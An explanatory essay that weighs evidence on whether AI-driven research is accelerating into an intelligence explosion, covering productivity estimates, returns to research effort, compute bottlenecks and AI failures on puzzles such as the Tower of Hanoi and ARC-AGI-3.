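thezvi argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that its Mythos model was a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the released models alone would be consistent with that explanation. Successive estimates also suggest that progress is speeding up. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and at about 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR arrived at 1.9 by adding newer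 unreleased models.

The newest models are only part of the explanation, because the estimate was already 1.7 without them. The rest may arise because the ECI trend follows the best model from any company, while METR follows Anthropic alone. If Anthropic sped up and its rivals didn't, the industry's best score could stay on its old trend. METR's lower figure of 1.4 with other companies' models fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Outsiders will have a better test when Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4 or their successors. If METR is right, those models should score well above the line that Anthropic's models followed before October 2025.

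### What the companies count

AI companies also publish measures of how much work their systems do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether the code was worth having.

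In the same post, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, people wrote the other 20 per cent, which is still 1.6 times the earlier total. So most of Claude's code probably added to what people would have written anyway. Some of it must be work that nobody used to think worth doing, and such work is likely to be less valuable on average than the code people wrote when each line took more effort.

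Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times the code speeds up research. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which gave an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. The effect depends on coding's share of research. In a simple model of the kind Cotra used, if coding is half of research and the other half is unchanged, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. If coding is a third of research, output doubles. If the 80 per cent of the code that Claude wrote is worth only half as much per line as the old code, the total is worth 4.8 times the old output, and the two figures fall to about 2.2 and 1.7. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

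In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced a measure closer to research itself. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of each piece Claude had led.

Even if the figure is exactly right, it explains little of a doubled pace by itself. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without any help and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, projects would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI must mostly be making people faster at the work they still lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months therefore matters more for what it suggests about the future than for its effect so far. If the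 share kept growing, people's own pace would limit the company less and less.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This is a claim about what the system can do, and it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research goes. A company could have such an intern and gain little from it if people had to spend most of the saved time writing instructions and checking results. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI next aims to build a system by March 2028 that can itself advance research on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

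### Twelve times as productive, by their own estimate

The largest estimates come from employees. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the most capable internal model increased their productivity. They put it at about 12 times, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence.

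The change between the two polls is perhaps more informative than either result alone. If people exaggerated by the same factor in both, that factor cancels out in the comparison and the doubling remains. However, nobody knows whether the same people answered both polls or whether they had the same tasks in mind.

A 12-fold gain for individuals is also compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for chips to run it, and ten quick experiments may all fail. Cotra's calculation shows how an uplift of around 10 could shrink to a doubling, but this doesn't show that the 12-fold figure is accurate.

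Estimates of how much AI helps people also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher. Someone who uses AI to produce three reports in the time of one has tripled their speed, but the extra two may add little value. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

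Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected in its review that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the survey was poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The same weaknesses apply when surveys suggest that AI is having a huge effect.

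The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from an experiment that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025 (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

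The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 per cent. Even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, although they knew their projects well and their work was timed. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 per cent.

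The result is out of date as a measurement of AI tools, because the models were far weaker than today's, but it is still useful evidence about self-reports. The developers believed they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 8 instead of 12. But we have no good reason to expect the error to be the same size. People who have to remember how long a task took two years ago, and who now do many tasks they would never have attempted then, have much more room for error than people judging a task they have just finished.

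METR repeated the experiment with AI tools from late 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that returning developers spent 18 per cent less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers spent 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped up the developers, perhaps by much more than the estimates suggest.

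Its main reason is that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers AI speeds up most are presumably the most reluctant to give it up, so the experiment lost them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who applied. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR explaining that some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long any one task took. A trial at an AI company would have the same problem, because people there hand several tasks to agents and work on something else while the agents run.

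## Would diminishing returns or scarce compute stop the loop?

METR's staff found no clear bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back within a year. But the obstacles to an intelligence explosion would grow as it went on. Each software improvement may make the next one harder, and researchers who think a hundred times as fast may still have only the same chips to test their ideas on.

### Ideas get harder to find

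The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of their study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

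Chips still improved at a steady exponential rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A company with automated researchers wouldn't depend on hiring, so its research effort might grow faster than its problems get harder.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this balance with a "reproduction number", much like an epidemic's. Just as a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person, improvements in AI compound when the feedback from each one outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices a speed-up, and AI can also improve rapidly for other reasons while the number stays below 1.

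### What is r for AI software?

The returns to research effort, r, determine which effect is stronger when AI does all the research. If progress has been steady, we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) did this with published figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By one estimate, training methods become three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. This gives an r of 1, the borderline between a loop that speeds up and one that slows down.

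Other published estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers. The table applies the same calculation to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
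| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research effort is uncertain too. Every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times as high if research effort only doubled each year, and lower if it more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than it was when researchers made most of these estimates.

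Chan and colleagues' worked example implies an r of about 1.4. In 2024, Ege Erdil and co-authors estimated returns in several areas of software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write that these estimates show r could be above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and mixed across fields. The published estimates slightly favor an accelerating loop, but they vary far too widely to settle the matter.

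Even with a reliable value of r, we would not know how large the explosion would be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the initial speed-up, when AI takes over research, from the returns that follow. If automation immediately made progress ten times as fast and r were 0.8, the pace would decline from then on, but the company could still make several years' progress in the first year.

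Ord argues that recent economic models make growth towards infinity look easier than it is. He stresses the generation time, or how long one trip around the loop takes. If developers could never complete a trip in less than a month, for example, they could fit at most 12 into a year, however capable the researchers became. Progress could still accelerate as long as each trip brought a larger gain than the last, but it would not reach infinity by a definite date.

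### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad's objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* is mostly about how long the acceleration has to last. For machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, fast growth must continue through many rounds. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

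- Ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors showed.
- One component that nobody can improve may hold back a whole process.
- Energy, heat and the size of atoms limit what hardware can do.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

Thorstad also thinks the positive case is weak. Chalmers pointed out that fairly small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in what they can design. Thorstad answers that this supports at most the first steps beyond human level, since a pattern within the human range may not continue far outside it.

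Defenders of the explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put Bloom's estimate of falling research productivity into a model of the whole economy, and the model still produced explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result required several "mammoth assumptions."

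The reply to the bottleneck argument is that better AI may remove the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the human-only share of tasks. If each 1 per cent improvement in technology cuts that share by 0.5 per cent, people would still have to do about 71 per cent of the original human-only tasks after technology has doubled, and about 3 per cent after ten doublings. The bottleneck keeps shrinking only if AI keeps gaining new abilities as well as getting cheaper to run.

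Progress in the chess example can be called linear or exponential, depending on the scale. A given gap in chess ratings always means the same odds of winning, so a player who gains 100 points a year multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. The loop depends on how much extra research a better system produces. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for a self-sustaining acceleration is the same whatever units are used to measure capability.

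Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against growth by many orders of magnitude than against a shorter burst, which might still fit five or ten years of progress into one year.

### When researchers have to wait for experiments

Most simple models of the loop include researchers' thinking but not the chips they need for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. The inputs are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits progress.

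Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments. A simple formula for poor substitutes, with σ at 0.5, is

output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

With K fixed at 1, raising L from 1 to 100 lifts output only from 1 to 1.98. Even infinitely many researchers couldn't lift it above 2. If the two inputs count equally and multiply, output is √(L × K), and the same 100-fold rise in labour gives 10. The table adds a case of good substitutes, with σ at 2:

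| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | Inputs multiply (σ = 1) | Good substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require in each case. If labour and compute are good substitutes, r must exceed 1. If they multiply, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If they are poor substitutes, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. An r of 1.4 for research effort as a whole would be enough only if labour and compute were good substitutes, or if they multiplied and labour's weight were more than about 70 per cent.

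They then tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips will use many more chips per employee, but one that needs both in fixed proportions will not. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices.

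Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought far more of it. But experiments have to grow with the newest models to be informative about them. When they counted experiments near the size of the newest models instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

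Choosing between these results is hard because each version has a serious weakness. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. The second relies heavily on a guess. The companies didn't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

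Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. This estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, implies a very different ratio, with experimental compute nine times as large as final training compute. Definitions may explain some of the difference. A wrong ratio would do little harm if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

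*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, calls for better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. Companies could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Asking managers would be far less reliable, but it would cost almost nothing and still improve on the evidence that is public.

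The main reply to the compute objection is that automated researchers would learn more from each experiment. They could put weeks of thought into designing a single test, discard weak ideas before using any chips to test them, and use small models to predict what would happen in large ones. Suppose they learn to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size. The same chips then do the work of ten times as many, and in the formula for poor substitutes, 100 units of labour produce about 18 units of output instead of 1.98. The ceiling rises from 2 to 20, so the loop can speed up again, but only as long as the researchers keep finding such savings.

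Small experiments may also point researchers to the wrong methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods have improved more for large models than for small ones, as the first two rows of the table of r values show. If the best new methods work only at large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be unable to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. We can't tell from the historical record, because compute has never stopped growing.

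### How far is the present loop from sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI. This let them study the loop without first settling how labour and compute combine. Historically, doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points. If r is 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort, so the loop sustains itself when 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort. This works out at about 15 per cent more research per point.

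They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineering speed. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

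The estimate of 9 per cent may be too high, because staff probably overestimate their gains and faster individual work doesn't speed up all of research. But it may be too low for the latest models, because it is an average over more than a year and they probably add more per point than earlier ones. Anthropic's staff later reported that their uplift had doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October. If their answers measured research effort accurately, the improvement between those two models would pass the threshold as long as the newer one was no more than about 4.5 ECI points better.

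The threshold depends on r. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and the present loop would already exceed it. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The authors call their calibration very rough. The calibration is good evidence that the loop may be near the threshold, but much weaker evidence about which side it is on.

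A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. At 9 per cent per point, each improvement produces a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself. If that fraction stayed constant, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, but only while staff, chips and other outside inputs kept growing. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that would never run away.

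The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because AI's ability to find ideas could improve fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

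Naam calculated in his September 2026 essay that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with a little under twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If he means the same thing by strength as they do, the feedback would raise the long-run pace of progress by only about 11 to 25 per cent. METR's result is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop if AI caused most of the acceleration, though progress can temporarily exceed its long-run rate while a company adopts new tools.

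Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point but doubts that this would bring runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also says current systems are far from autonomous. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. A researcher who needed help with one in seven such tasks would need it several times a day. This is a reason to doubt that full automation has arrived, but we can't infer from it how strong the loop would be once it had.

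In October, Naam considered whether adding agents could make up for weak feedback. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop altogether. *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts more friction and repetition as companies add compute and agents. If either is right, λ falls as the workforce grows, whereas the growth equation holds it constant. Naam admits that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like. Speed is also useful in itself, since a company that solves problems of ordinary difficulty ten times as fast will improve its models sooner.

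Some critics think recent progress owes more to spending than to feedback. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports their observation that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but growth in the compute used to run experiments and AI agents could still be a cause. If it caused much of the acceleration, progress would slow when growth in the supply of chips for those uses slowed.

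The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would only halve. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

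The authors also think an explosion in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn from as little data as people do. A narrow explosion might produce such a method and so become broad.

### Limits outside the laboratory

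How much the supply of chips limits a software explosion depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. The world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If labour is a poor substitute, AI progress can't grow faster than that for long. If it is a good substitute, a software explosion could run on chips that companies already have, and a shortage would matter mainly once they wanted to deploy the results.

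Power shortages and political opposition would slow the loop mostly by limiting compute, since chips need electricity to run experiments and data centres need local approval. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money may also be a limit. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and spending can't grow much faster than the economy indefinitely. If the loop depends on more chips, economic growth would then limit its speed, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

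Physical experiments mostly limit what AI can do for the world. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for about 80 per cent. Garicano makes the same point about medicine in an interview (Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). AI can invent any number of cancer drugs, but each must still go through years of trials and approvals. He expects AI to be about as big as the Industrial Revolution, but not to produce the growth rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict.

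These delays would do little to slow an explosion in a data centre, because better training software doesn't require patients or uranium, but they would slow one that depended on new chip factories. They also help explain why even fully automated research might not transform the economy by itself. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

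*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about slow adoption. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its use in products, and the spread of those products through society. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

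Some evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, published in July 2026, notes that AI was by then solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while most people's daily lives had hardly changed.

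But an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms before it uses its own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop the first stages of an explosion. It could matter later, because investors now pay for most of the chips, expecting future revenue. If customers took too long to arrive, the money for experiments could run out while the software was still improving.

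## Do current AI systems fail at simple tasks, and does it matter?

Scarce chips and harder problems can slow the loop only once AI is able to run it. Many sceptics think present systems are nowhere near that point, because they fail at things a child can do. The argument goes like this:

1. An intelligence explosion requires AI with general intelligence.
2. A system with general intelligence could do the simple tasks that children manage.
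3. Current systems can't do some of those tasks.
4. Therefore current systems lack general intelligence, and no explosion is near.

Failures at simple tasks show at most that today's systems can't start an intelligence explosion. Whether one is near also depends on how quickly those failures disappear, so we need to know how each failure has changed over time, as well as its present state.

### Letters and long sums

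The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry". In 2024, chatbots often answered two instead of three. A language model doesn't receive letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, and a common word may arrive as one or two pieces that don't show its spelling. A model can avoid the mistake by writing the word out letter by letter before counting, or by running a one-line program. *These 5 quirks reveal how AI doesn’t think like we do* (Hulick, 2026) traces strange behaviour in chatbots to differences between how people and AI learn and reason. The letter-counting mistake has a simpler cause, the form in which the model receives text, so it is poor evidence about reasoning.

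Arithmetic is a better test. Patel's model of 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In October of that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, discussed a system that still got many multiplications wrong after its developers had trained it on 50 million records of worked arithmetic. Marcus (2023) wrote in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* that a 70 per cent success rate would be great for basketball free throws but terrible for multiplication. A pocket calculator gets every product right because it applies a rule, and Marcus concluded that the model had never learned that rule.

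Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation. They gave three models from 2025 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a list. At each step of a long sum, a model has to attend to one pair of digits and a carry, and ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli propose that its attention is always very slightly off. The errors add up along the sum until they cross a threshold, and the model writes a wrong digit. If errors can go in two independent directions, their formula becomes

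accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(εc²))

where c is the length of the task and ε is the model's noise level. Suppose that ε is 0.0001. The model then gets 98 per cent of sums right at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100, 22 per cent at length 200 and 6 per cent at length 400. From outside, it seems to know how to add and then to forget, although nothing about how it works has changed.

The formula fitted most of the tasks closely but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models. Still, the work shows that a model can fail at long sums even when it has the rule for short ones. Raju and Netrapalli add that the tasks have no direct practical interest, since models can easily write code to solve them.

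### Apple's puzzles

The most widely debated evidence of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025 (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

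A simple way to move eight disks is to move the top seven to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the seven on top of it. The same method works for the seven, and so on down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight, and they almost never succeeded with more. Two other results were harder to explain away. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The models also failed at about the same size when Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out.

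The most famous reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out the solution for roughly 12 disks. The models failed well before that, so Lawsen suggested that they had cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

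Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around the 40th of 255 moves with eight disks. This is a good answer, because a model that stops early leaves its list of moves unfinished but doesn't put a disk in the wrong place. They also removed the randomness from one model's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed.

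Lawsen's other objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, has held up better. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple researchers counted those cases as failures. They have since dropped those cases, but point out that the models already began to fail at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

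Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the problem. The model still failed with about eight disks or more. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but did much worse with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The original paper was therefore right about the Tower of Hanoi, and its critics were right about River Crossing.

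The dispute continues with newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a system with real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grew, so a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching.

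This inference is weak, because going from six disks to eight roughly quadruples the number of moves. In the example of long sums, a small, constant noise alone cut accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent when the length quadrupled from 50 to 200. For this reason, Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative explanation to a "collapse of reasoning". However, noise doesn't explain Apple's finding that the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

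The puzzle is also a poor example for the sceptical argument. Both the models and many children can solve it with three disks, but few adults could dictate 255 moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use programs, and they compare this to a maths exam that tests whether a student understands integration. The restriction makes sense for testing what a model can do unaided, but a company that wants its AI to do research would let it write the program.

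### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test on which extra tools and practice should help less. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill with enough data. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after 100 games and another needs 10,000, they play equally well, but the first is better at learning chess.

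Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, show a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. AI systems scored below 20 per cent for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Then a prize competition in 2024 brought rapid progress, and its winner scored 55.5 per cent with limited computing power. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers want every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". They made a harder version, on which the 2025 winner scored 24 per cent.

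The third version consists of simple video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games in March, people could solve all of them and the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. No other test supported so well the sceptics' premise that current AI systems fail at simple tasks.

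It did so for about six months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The two set-ups use different harnesses, a harness being the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
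|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. This is like playing an unfamiliar game while losing your train of thought after every move and relying on a notepad. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses the record of the game when the record gets too long.

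OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action and, in long games, its oldest moves. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

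The score from the Standard harness is the right one for measuring progress between models, and on it OpenAI went from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Many reports instead compared 7.8 with 99.9 per cent, although those figures come from different set-ups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own report did this too. The 99.9 per cent score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future system with general intelligence should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

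The claim that people solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game can be solved by some people, not that each person can solve them all. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. OpenAI estimates that the average participant would score 48 per cent on the public games, on a scale that rewards using few actions. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate uses the official records of play. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

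Within a game, Astra learns faster than most people. But Chollet's measure of intelligence also accounts for a learner's prior knowledge and practice, and Astra's training included far more text and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

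### What still fails in late 2026

Astra's results in the Standard harness are evidence of a remaining weakness. Astra was the best model ARC Prize had ever tested, but with no memory except its own notes, it still missed more than a third of the available score. It also did worse with a little reasoning (17.5 per cent) than with none (35.2 per cent), which we would not expect of a person.

Sceptics can no longer safely cite commercial video games as tasks that AI systems fail at. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It had also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. However, OpenAI mentions only the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players rewrite the rules as they go.

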